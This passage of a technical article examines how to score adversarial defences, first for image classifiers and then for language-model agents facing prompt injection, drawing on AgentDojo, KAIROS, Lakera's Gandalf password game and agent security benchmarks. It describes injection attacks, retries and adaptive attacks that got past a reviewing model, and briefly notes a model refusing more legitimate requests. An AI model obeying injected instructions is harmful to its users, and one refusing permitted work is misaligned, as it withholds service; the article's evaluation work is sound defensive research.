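If attackers controlled half of the inputs and all errors were equally bad, the undefended network and the TRADES network would do equally well. But they tie only near that rate, at 49.9%. At π = 10%, the undefended network scores 58.5% and the TRADES network 45.3%. Someone who sees only two scores of about 32.5% cannot tell that this 13-point difference exists or that every attack on the undefended network succeeds.

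### The harmonic mean

The harmonic mean prevents a model with no robustness from scoring well:

H = 2cr / (c + r)

The same formula combines precision and recall into the F1 score. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, called it the Harmonic Robustness Score. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, reintroduced it as the Natural-Robustness Ratio.

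Devaguptapu and colleagues compared hand-designed networks with networks found by automated search, all trained without adversarial training. They wanted a score that was low whenever either clean or attacked accuracy was very low. ProxylessNAS, one of the automated designs, had 97.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.22% under a PGD attack. The plain mean of these is 50.6%, but the harmonic mean is 6.2%. DenseNet-169, a hand-made design, had 94.74% and 26.21%, which give a plain mean of 60.5% and a harmonic mean of 41.1%.

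The harmonic mean equals the plain mean minus a penalty for the gap between the accuracies:

H = (c + r)/2 − (c − r)² / (2(c + r))

B-MTARD on CIFAR-10 has c = 88.20% and r = 47.44%. The plain mean is 67.8%, and subtracting the penalty of 6.1 points gives H = 61.7%.

### The weight implied by a harmonic mean

The formula appears to treat the two accuracies alike, but a small change in one is usually worth more than the same change in the other. The derivatives are

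∂H/∂c = 2r² / (c + r)² and ∂H/∂r = 2c² / (c + r)²

Dividing the second by their sum gives the implied weight on robust accuracy:

w = c² / (c² + r²)

For B-MTARD, the weight on robust accuracy is about 78%, so one point of robust accuracy is worth as much as 3.5 points of clean accuracy. The weight is 50% only when clean accuracy (c) equals robust accuracy (r), and it rises as r falls. It is 62% for the model that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 and 99.8% for the ordinary traffic-sign network. At r = 0, the weight is 100%, and no improvement in clean accuracy can raise the score.

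A comparison between two models has its own exact weight. The model with the higher robust accuracy has the higher harmonic mean when

Δr/Δc > r₁r₂ / (c₁c₂)

A weighted average ranks two defences in the same order as the harmonic mean if the weight on attacked accuracy is w = c₁c₂/(c₁c₂ + r₁r₂), where c₁ and c₂ are their clean accuracies and r₁ and r₂ are their attacked accuracies. For B-MTARD and RSLAD, w is 75.4%. This is well above 54.3%, the attack rate at which their weighted averages are equal, so RSLAD has the higher harmonic mean, at 63.4%. B-MTARD has the highest plain mean of the nine defences that Zhao and colleagues tested on this network, but only the fifth-highest harmonic mean.

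Devaguptapu and colleagues also define a version with an adjustable parameter, which they call β. It has a different meaning from the β in the traffic-sign experiments:

H_β = (1 + β²)cr / (β²c + r)

They interpret β as the importance of robust accuracy relative to clean accuracy, and they set it to 1 because they have no preference between the two. But for their ResNet-18, with 93.48% clean accuracy and 24.27% robust accuracy, β = 1 implies a weight of 94% on robust accuracy.

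An operator could try to choose β to match an attack rate. The implied weight is β²c²/(β²c² + r²), which equals π when

β = (r/c) × √(π/(1 − π))

At π = 20%, this gives 0.27 for B-MTARD and 0.30 for RSLAD. No single β corresponds to the same attack rate for every model, so an operator with an estimate of π should use the weighted average directly.

### Arguments for and against the harmonic mean

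The harmonic mean has some appeal when nobody knows the attack rate, because it cannot give a good score to a model that fails completely under attack. It can also be read as a crude allowance for attackers who seek out weak models. Substituting π = c/(c + r) into the weighted average gives exactly H. The harmonic mean is therefore the expected accuracy if attackers control 50% of inputs when a model is as accurate under attack as without one, and a growing share as its robust accuracy falls. For B-MTARD, that share is 65%. (The implied weight of 78% is higher because a gain in r also lowers the assumed attack rate.)

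Attackers may well prefer weak models, but there is no evidence that they follow this formula. The attack rate it assumes is at least half whenever r is at most c, and measured rates are much lower. When attackers control 1% of inputs, a weight of 78% on attacked accuracy is justified only if an error on an attacked input is about 342 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. An operator who believes this should state the ratio.

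The harmonic mean's penalty for imbalance is also hard to justify, since operators lose money through errors, not through the gap between two accuracies. Gowda and colleagues write that a low harmonic mean suggests the model may favour one accuracy over the other, but it can also mean that both are mediocre. A model with 60% on each has a harmonic mean of 60%, below B-MTARD's 61.7%.

The harmonic mean can even select a model that is never the best at any fixed weight. Take three invented models:

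| | c | r | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 35% | 51.2% |
| Model B | 55% | 55% | 55.0% |
| Model C | 74% | 44% | 55.2% |

Model C has the highest harmonic mean, but at every weight on robust accuracy, at least one of the other two models has a higher weighted average. Model A scores higher than Model C when the weight is below 70%, and Model B does when it is above 63.3%.

A weak attack inflates a harmonic mean more than a plain one. When r is close to zero, each point of error in r changes H by almost two points, compared with half a point for the plain mean. The ResNet-18 that Devaguptapu and colleagues tested had a harmonic mean of 38.5%, based on 24.27% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. Zhao and colleagues measured 0% for their own undefended ResNet-18 with 20 steps and the same limit on pixel changes. The networks differ, but such a large gap suggests that the earlier attack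 was too weak. If the first network's true accuracy under attack were 1%, its harmonic mean would fall to 2.0%, while its plain mean would fall from 58.9% to 47.2%.

### The minimum and a floor on clean accuracy

Another way to prevent a high accuracy from hiding a low one is to score each model by the lower of the two. Since attacked accuracy r is normally no higher than clean accuracy c, the minimum is r, and clean accuracy has no effect. A model with 51% on both would rank above one with 88% clean and 50% attacked accuracy. The minimum is the accuracy an operator can guarantee if attackers might control every input, so it suits only systems with no limit on the attack rate.

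An operator can instead set a floor on clean accuracy, reject every model below it, and pick the most robust of the rest. The table applies these rules to the ten versions of the CIFAR-10 network that Zhao and colleagues trained, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Rule | Choice | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, π = 5% | Undefended | 94.57% | 0% |
| Equal weights | B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% |
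| Harmonic mean | RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% |
| Minimum | RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% |
| Floor of 84% | SCORE | 84.43% | 49.25% |
| Floor of 85% | B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% |
| Floor of 90% | Undefended | 94.57% | 0% |

With a clean-accuracy floor of 84%, the operator would choose SCORE, although no attack rate makes its weighted average the highest. RSLAD misses this floor by 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000. If the floor rose from 88.2% to 88.3%, the operator would switch from B-MTARD to the undefended network, and robust accuracy would fall from 47.44% to zero. The standard error of B-MTARD's clean accuracy is about 0.3 points, so a different set of test images could also have caused this switch.

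A floor makes sense when a contract or regulation sets a limit, or when users would abandon a product below a certain accuracy. Even then, the operator can use the floor only to remove unacceptable models, and compare the rest by weighted average. With a floor of 84% and an attack rate of 20%, the operator would choose B-MTARD, whether or not the undefended network is included in the comparison. If the operator maximised r alone, the choice would be SCORE.

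### How much the rankings differ in practice

Gowda and colleagues use the harmonic mean to evaluate CURE, a form of adversarial training that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on clean and attacked images. In their main comparison, they measure r with the CW attack. For WideResNet-34-10, a large network, trained on CIFAR-10, CURE has the highest harmonic mean at 67.60%, ahead of LAS-AT at 67.19%.

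The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with AutoAttack, which lowers CURE's robust accuracy from 55.25% to 52.10% and LAS-AT's from 55.45% to 53.58%. CURE falls to third place by harmonic mean, with 65.19% against 65.79% for LAS-AT, but still has the highest plain mean of clean and robust accuracy. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally bad, CURE is better than LAS-AT when the attack rate is below 55%, which covers nearly any realistic rate. On the smaller ResNet-18, CURE comes first by both means under AutoAttack.

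Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, report both means. Their method, RPAT, adds a term to adversarial training that encourages the network's output to change steadily as the perturbation grows. Halfway between a clean image and its attacked version, the output should also be about halfway. They combined it with an existing method, ReBAT, and compared the result, RPAT++, with earlier methods. The four highest plain means for one CIFAR-10 network, PreActResNet-18, were:

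| Method | c | r | Plain mean (rank) | Harmonic mean (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+SWA | 84.06% | 49.82% | 66.94% (1) | 62.56% (3) |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82% (2) | 63.07% (1) |
| WA | 83.50% | 49.89% | 66.70% (3) | 62.46% (4) |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 66.41% (4) | 62.70% (2) |

KD+SWA scores higher than RPAT++ at any attack rate below 54.8%. Their plain means differ by only about an eighth of a point, so neither method has a clear lead at equal weights.

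The plain and harmonic means can also disagree about whether a change is an improvement. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to TRADES on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 79.67% to 80.02% and robust accuracy fell from 47.62% to 47.47%. The plain mean rose by 0.10 points and the harmonic mean fell by 0.02 points. In a score weighted by attack rate, the version with RPAT does better at rates below 70%.

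The plain mean and the harmonic mean often rank the same method first. Under either mean, RPAT++ leads on CIFAR-100 and on the larger WideResNet-34-10 network. Lower ranks change more. For example, among the 13 methods that Wang and Liu compare on the larger network, CURE is fifth by plain mean but ninth by harmonic mean, the measure its developers chose.

None of the rules gives a lower score when a change improves one accuracy and leaves the other alone. In 2026, Wang and colleagues studied training images that an attacker can push across a class border with a tenth of the usual pixel change. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training had almost no effect on robust accuracy and, at a suitable setting, raised clean accuracy. This would raise the harmonic mean and any weighted average with π below 1, but by different amounts. Starting from B-MTARD's accuracies, one extra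 point of clean accuracy raises the plain mean by 0.5 points, the harmonic mean by about 0.24, and the weighted average at π = 1% by 0.99.

Publishing both means adds no information beyond the clean accuracy c and the attacked accuracy r. If M is the plain mean and H is the harmonic mean, then c and r are M ± √(M(M − H)), which gives 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT++. Readers who have c and r can compute either mean, or the weighted average for their own attack rate.

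### What to print beside a score

A combined score is useful to other people only if they can replace its weight and judge its inputs. Authors should therefore publish the following with it:

- **Both accuracies.** Give c and r for every model, measured on the same images, and state how refusals count.
- **The attack.** Name it, with its limit on changes and its number of steps, and state whether anyone adapted it to the defence. CURE's fall from first place to third came from a change of attack alone.
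- **The weight and its source.** State whether π comes from logs, an assumption or a convention. If the weight includes costs, give π and the cost ratio separately. For a harmonic mean, give the implied weight.
- **Error bars.** Give the number of test images and the number of training runs. With 40 images, one answer can decide a ranking.
- **The choice of checkpoint and settings.** State which score the authors used to choose them, and on which images. Choosing the best of 11 settings on the test images would make the reported result too high.

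The choice of checkpoint matters because robust accuracy often falls late in adversarial training while clean accuracy continues to rise. For standard adversarial training of a PreActResNet-18, Gowda and colleagues report 82.50% clean accuracy and 48.21% under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, and 83.99% and 42.46% at the last one. The last checkpoint has the higher weighted average at any attack rate below 20.6%, so a researcher who keeps only the most robust checkpoint discards the one that many operators would want.

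Wang and Liu chose their checkpoints by accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and used AutoAttack only for the final test.

A complete report for B-MTARD could be as short as this: "On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy c is 88.20%, and accuracy r under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 is 47.44%. We ran no adaptive attack. At an assumed attack rate of 20%, treating errors on clean and attacked images as equally serious, the combined score S is 80.05% ± 0.60 points (95% interval, test sampling only). B-MTARD and the undefended network score equally at an attack rate of 11.8%. We kept the checkpoint with the highest equally weighted score."

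## Scoring language model applications and agents

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so one accuracy describes how it performs under attack. An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, can complete the user's task, the attacker's, both or neither. An evaluator therefore needs three measurements:

- Benign utility, b, is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when no attack is present.
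- Utility under attack, u, is the share of users' tasks it completes when an attack is present.
- The attack success rate, a, is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Why a blocked attack is not a completed task

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases. The agent ran on GPT-4.1.

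| Defence | b | u | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's task after untrusted text) | 87.6% | 63.7% | 44.6% |
| Injection detector | 40.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% |
| Progent (restricts which tools the agent may call) | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL (follows a program written before the task starts) | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| KAIROS | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% |

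Without a defence, u and a add up to 106.8%, so in at least 6.8% of cases the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted. With the detector, they add up to 33.5%, so in at least 66.5% of cases neither got what they wanted. An evaluator who used 1 − a as the robust accuracy would score the detector at 90.5%, even though the agent completed fewer than a quarter of its tasks under attack.

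An attack can also fail because the agent can't carry out the steps it requires. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each attack on a web-browsing agent with a harmless task that needs the same clicks and typing, and excludes the case from the attack success rate if the agent fails at both. Agent-E showed it could carry out the required steps in 61.33% of cases, and 20.24% of the attacks in those cases succeeded. Counting every case would lower its attack success rate to about 12%. Skyvern 2.0 showed it could carry out the steps in 85.25% of cases, and its rate would fall from 41.99% to about 36%.

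The corrected rate is the better measure of a defence, and it is a better guide to what could happen if the operator switches to a more capable model. But if the operator will run the agent unchanged, the uncorrected rate is better for estimating losses, since an attack does no damage if the agent isn't capable of completing it.

### Attackers who can try again

If a defence blocks each attempt independently 95% of the time, the chance that it blocks 20 attempts in a row is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In general, an attacker with n independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

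1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth. The slower rise suggests that attacks succeed easily in some test scenarios and almost always fail in others. An evaluator should therefore measure success after as many attempts as real attackers can make, instead of extrapolating from one.

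The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. The attack success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% with safeguards, but in a restricted coding environment it was 0% even without safeguards.

### D-SEC: separate sessions for users and attackers

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, built repeated attempts into the score itself. Their framework, D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), counts sessions instead of single requests. A session is a series of prompts from one person, who sees each reply before writing the next prompt. The framework keeps attackers' sessions and ordinary users' sessions apart and measures one rate on each:

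- The attacker failure rate is the share of attackers' sessions in which every attack fails.
- The session completion rate is the share of users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

The developer then chooses the defence with the highest value of

V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility

Security is normally the attacker failure rate, and utility is the session completion rate. Their weighted average has the same form as weighted robust accuracy, with λ as the weight on ordinary users. But the developer chooses λ by preference, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the definition doesn't tie it to the share of sessions that belong to attackers. A developer whose users complain about refusals might raise λ even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

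V equals the expected share of sessions that end well only if λ = 1 − π, where π is the share of sessions that belong to attackers. If a successful attack does more harm than a blocked user session, λ should be 1 − w, where w is the attackers' share after weighting each session by the harm a bad outcome would do. For example, if 1% of sessions are attacks and one successful attack does as much harm as 20 blocked user sessions, w is 16.8% and λ should be about 0.83.

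### The Gandalf experiment

Pfister and colleagues at the security company Lakera collected their attacks through an online game called Gandalf, in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Entering the right password proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful. In October and November 2024, the team gathered 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, each covering one player's attempts at one level.

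Each player was randomly assigned one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser, or a chatbot that may only discuss wizards. After two easy levels, each player faced three defences in random order: a filter that looks for certain words, a second call to the model to check the conversation, and a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that describes common tricks. The last level combined all three.

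Single-attempt tests would have missed many of the successes. When the general chatbot ran on GPT-4 with the long system prompt, players succeeded in 7% of sessions, and those who succeeded needed 33.9 prompts on average.

The attacker failure rate also depends on who is attacking. On the same chatbot, 93% of sessions failed against the long prompt but only 78% failed against the combined defence, which includes the long prompt. The rate was lower because only players who had already beaten the other three defences reached the combined one, not because it is weaker. Players who got bored and left also count as failed attackers, though someone with money at stake might have kept going.

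### How the choice of benign prompts changed the result

To measure utility, Pfister and colleagues ran two sets of harmless prompts through the general chatbot. The first was a random sample of 1,000 from a public collection of conversations. The second was 60 prompts they wrote to resemble attacks, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

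| Defence | Attacker failure rate | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 66% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Model as checker | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Long system prompt | 88% | 0.1% | 11.9% |

With the ordinary prompts, the long system prompt is better than the other two defences on both measures, so it scores highest at every λ. With the borderline prompts, the share of user sessions completed is 10.2 points higher with the checker, while the share of attackers stopped is 32 points higher with the long prompt. The long prompt therefore scores higher only if the weight on security exceeds 10.2/(10.2 + 32), or 24%. This break-even weight is very uncertain, because the false-alarm rates appear to come from seven blocked prompts out of 59 for one defence and one out of 59 for the other.

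These figures assume that each user sends one prompt, although attackers could send as many as they liked. If a user sent ten borderline prompts and false alarms were independent, the session would be uninterrupted 28% of the time with the long system prompt and 84% of the time with the checker. The break-even weight on security would rise from 24% to 64%. Few users would send ten such prompts in a row, but the break-even weight depends on session length, so both rates should be calculated for sessions of realistic length.

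The session completion rate also misses any harm a defence does without causing a refusal. GPT-4's typical reply to a harmless request was about 15% shorter with the long system prompt than without a defence. Pfister and colleagues treat this as a sign of lower quality, but a shorter answer may be just as useful.

### The best combination depends on λ

Pfister and colleagues then asked how to combine the three defences. They took the last prompt from each session in the general and wizard applications, removed those that even a weak system prompt blocked, and sent the rest to all three defences. Each defence either objects or doesn't, which gives eight possible patterns and 256 possible rules for when to block. They searched all of these for the rule with the highest V, using the borderline prompts to measure utility:

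| λ | V, block if any defence objects | V, block only if all object | V, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Blocking a prompt when any of the three defences flags it stops 87% of the attacks but lets only 62% of the harmless prompts through. Blocking only when all three flag it stops 15% of the attacks and lets 99% of the harmless prompts through. The two rules score the same at λ = 0.66. The best rule is to block everything at λ = 0 and nothing at λ = 1.

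If all errors are equally harmful, every attack rate below 25% falls between the last two rows. At an attack rate of 1%, λ would be 0.99, and blocking nothing would score 0.99, higher than both simple rules. A developer who picked λ = 0.5 because it sounded balanced would choose a much stricter defence than that attack rate justifies, unless a successful attack were about 99 times as harmful as a blocked legitimate request.

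A defence can also use the session's history. Pfister and colleagues tested a rule that ends a session after a fixed number of blocked prompts. With a limit of three, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded with a final prompt that no defence caught, because earlier prompts in the same sessions had raised alarms. On GPT-4, the combined defence has a false-alarm rate of 1.9% for ordinary prompts and 26.3% for borderline ones. If false alarms are independent, an honest user who sends ten prompts has a 99.9% chance of staying under the limit with ordinary prompts, but only a 49% chance with borderline ones.

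### Two versions of Net Resilient Performance

Researchers who test agents often multiply two rates instead of averaging them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, introduced Net Resilient Performance:

NRP = b × (1 − a)

One test of 13 models scored each agent by multiplying the share of tasks it completed without attacks by the share of attacks that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task when nobody attacked it, and attacks succeeded 56.44% of the time, so it scored 43.56%. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest attack success rate, at 19.01%, but completed no tasks and scored zero. An equally weighted average would have given it 40.5%. Multiplying the two rates is useful for excluding agents that are safe only because they can't do anything.

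A year later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, used the same name for a different formula:

NRP = u × (1 − a)

This benchmark covers agents that find and call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some of its attacks add a malicious tool described as the best one available. An agent never faces that choice in a benign test, so Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that benign performance is a poor predictor of performance under attack. Their version of the score gives benign tasks no weight, as if every task were attacked.

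Both factors in the second formula describe the same attacked tasks. Their product equals the share of tasks in which the agent both serves the user and resists the attacker only if the two outcomes are independent. GPT-5 completed 84.33% of tasks under attack and resisted 62.83% of attacks (37.17% succeeded), which gives a product of 52.99%. The true share could be anywhere from 47.2% to 62.8%. An evaluator who has the results of each run can count that share directly.

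An average score over several models depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the score is calculated. Agent Security Bench reports an average NRP of 15.64%, which is the average benign utility multiplied by one minus the average attack success rate. The average of the 13 individual NRP scores is 12.5%. The first figure is higher because the more capable models in this test also tended to be easier to attack.

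### The weights implied by a product

Let s = 1 − a, the share of attacks that fail. One extra point of benign utility raises b × s by s points, and one extra point of resistance raises it by b points. The implied weight on resistance is therefore

w = b / (b + s)

For KAIROS on AgentDojo, b is 85.1% and s is 97.3%, so the weight is 47%. For GPT-4o in Agent Security Bench, b is 79.00% and s is 35.59%, so the weight is 69%. Like the harmonic mean, the product puts more weight on resistance as resistance falls, though less steeply. (The product is in fact the harmonic mean multiplied by the plain mean.)

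When comparing two systems, the exact weight is

w = (b₁ + b₂) / (b₁ + b₂ + s₁ + s₂)

In Agent Security Bench, LLaMA3-70B completed 66.50% of benign tasks and resisted 45.16% of attacks. The product of these rates, its NRP, is 30.03%, compared with 28.12% for GPT-4o. But with a weighted average of the two rates, the models tie when attack resistance has a weight of 56.6%, and GPT-4o scores higher at any lower weight. NRP ranks LLaMA3-70B higher because, for this pair, it implicitly gives attack resistance a weight of 64%.

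Even when both rates are close to 100%, the implied weight is about half. If 1% of tasks are attacked, the 47% weight for KAIROS makes sense only if one successful attack does as much harm as about 87 failed benign tasks. That ratio may be reasonable for an agent with access to a bank account but excessive for one that summarises news.

### A high score with few tasks completed under attack

KAIROS runs an agent inside a virtual machine and checks every change to the user's files and every network request before it takes effect. It follows a written policy and releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. KAIROS holds most other actions while the agent carries on as if they had happened. A second language model later decides whether to release or cancel them, based on what the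 agent did in the meantime.

Holding actions is harmless if nothing depends on them, but long tasks often have steps that do. Hempel and colleagues also tested KAIROS on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attacked cases in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. The agent ran on GPT-4o. The last two columns apply both versions of NRP to the results:

| Defence | b | u | a | b × (1 − a) | u × (1 − a) |
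|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% | 43.6% | 38.6% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text as data) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| KAIROS | 51.7% | 37.1% | 1.7% | 50.8% | 36.5% |

Hempel and colleagues use the first version as their main measure, and KAIROS ranks first by a wide margin. Under attack, it completed 37.1% of users' tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. The first version leaves out u, so this lower completion rate doesn't affect the score. With the second version, KAIROS ranks third, behind two defences that let more than a quarter of attacks succeed.

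The formula can give a higher score to a defence that completes no tasks under attack. Suppose a defence shuts the agent down at the first sign of an attack, never raises a false alarm and otherwise matches KAIROS. It would score 51.7%, higher than KAIROS, without completing any tasks under attack.

Hempel and colleagues report u and explain why it fell. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. On AgentDojo, where the tasks are more predictable, KAIROS has the highest u of the defences they tested with GPT-4.1 and ranks first on either version of the score.

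### A score weighted by the attack rate

An operator who has all three rates can use them directly. Let π be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and let h be the harm from one successful attack, measured in completed tasks. The expected net number of completed tasks per task attempted is

T = (1 − π)b + π(u − ha)

The first term covers benign tasks. The second covers attacked tasks, each of which contributes u completed tasks on average, minus the expected harm. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the formula doesn't require knowing how often the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. But it assumes that a completed task is worth the same whether or not an attack also succeeds. If h is zero, T has the same form as weighted robust accuracy, with b and u in place of c and r.

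If one system has higher benign utility by Δb and the other has a net advantage of G on each attacked task, they break even at

π* = Δb / (Δb + G)

where G is the second system's gain in u plus h times its reduction in a. The table gives T for three of the AgentDyn systems, as net completed tasks per 100 attempted:

| Defence | π = 1%, h = 1 | π = 1%, h = 10 | π = 1%, h = 100 | π = 10%, h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
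| None | 52.9 | 49.5 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 62.9 | 60.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| KAIROS | 51.5 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 48.5 |

When successful attacks do little harm, KAIROS loses more tasks than it saves. If one successful attack does as much harm as 10 completed tasks do good (h = 10), KAIROS scores higher than prompt sandwiching once the attack rate passes 4.0%. With h = 100, the threshold is 0.39%. At an attack rate of 1%, KAIROS is the better choice if h is above about 40. An agent that picked web pages the way the Common Crawl archive does would meet injections in only about 0.016% of its tasks, and h would then have to exceed about 2,500 for KAIROS to be the better choice.

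The benign figures are too imprecise to settle the comparison with prompt sandwiching. The agent completed 38 of 60 tasks with sandwiching and 31 with KAIROS. Hempel and colleagues ran KAIROS only once and took the other rows from the benchmark's publication. If the true benign utilities were equal, KAIROS would be better at every attack rate above zero, provided that the harm from a successful attack exceeded about two thirds of the value of a completed task.

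On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS beats Progent and the undefended agent on all three measurements, so its T is higher for any π and h. Sandwiching again has slightly higher benign utility, but KAIROS has the higher T once the attack rate exceeds 5.0% with h = 1, or 0.59% with h = 10. CaMeL lets through fewer attacks than KAIROS but completes less than half as many benign tasks. At an attack rate of 1%, CaMeL would be worth choosing only if one successful attack were as bad as failing about 1,900 tasks.

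If attackers can retry during a task, *a* must be the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the evaluator should measure *u* under the same series of attempts.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Most of these attack success rates come from attacks written before the defence existed, so they tend to overstate security, as image benchmarks do when they include no adaptive attack. Pfister and colleagues add that model developers can easily block many of the attacks in public benchmarks.

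Hempel and colleagues also ran KAIROS on AutoDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the fixed attacks. The two tests used different agents and shared only some tasks, so the change isn't due to the attacker alone. Hempel and colleagues call the adaptive result a lower bound, because this attacker was told only whether each attempt had worked, while a real one might know the policy and study the model that reviews held actions. The attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewing model treated the attacker's instructions as authorised.

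When π is 1% and h is 100, T falls by 6.1 tasks per 100 if the true attack success rate is 6.1 points higher than the measured one.

Fixed sets also become outdated. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a paper on benchmarks for agents that do security work, compares a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods is updated as people's purchases change. The paper also warns that an agent may behave safely in one run and unsafely in the next, so a single run or an average can hide the worst cases. It recommends repeating each task and reporting the spread, the worst result and the frequency of serious failures.

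### What system cards provide

To compute T, an operator needs b, u and a for the same tasks and safeguards, and the number of attempts at which a was measured. The publicly reported figures from system cards are mostly attack success rates. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives about 0.05% for attacks typed by the user and 3.77% for instructions hidden in material the agent reads. It cautions that these rates are not the probability of a breach in real use. If attempts were independent, a 3.77% success rate would give an attacker with 20 attempts a 54% chance of at least one success.

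Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack in this setting. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

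Neither figure measures how much useful work the agent completes, with or without an attack. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor on cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, but it also refused more legitimate ones. A score based only on attacks would reflect the improvement but not the additional refusals of legitimate requests.

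Operators comparing newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, can look for all three rates in the models' system cards. If a card gives only a, they can measure b by running the agent on a sample of their own tasks, and u by repeating those tasks with injections added. Benign utility from a different benchmark is not a sound substitute, because the developer may have measured it without the safeguards that lowered a.
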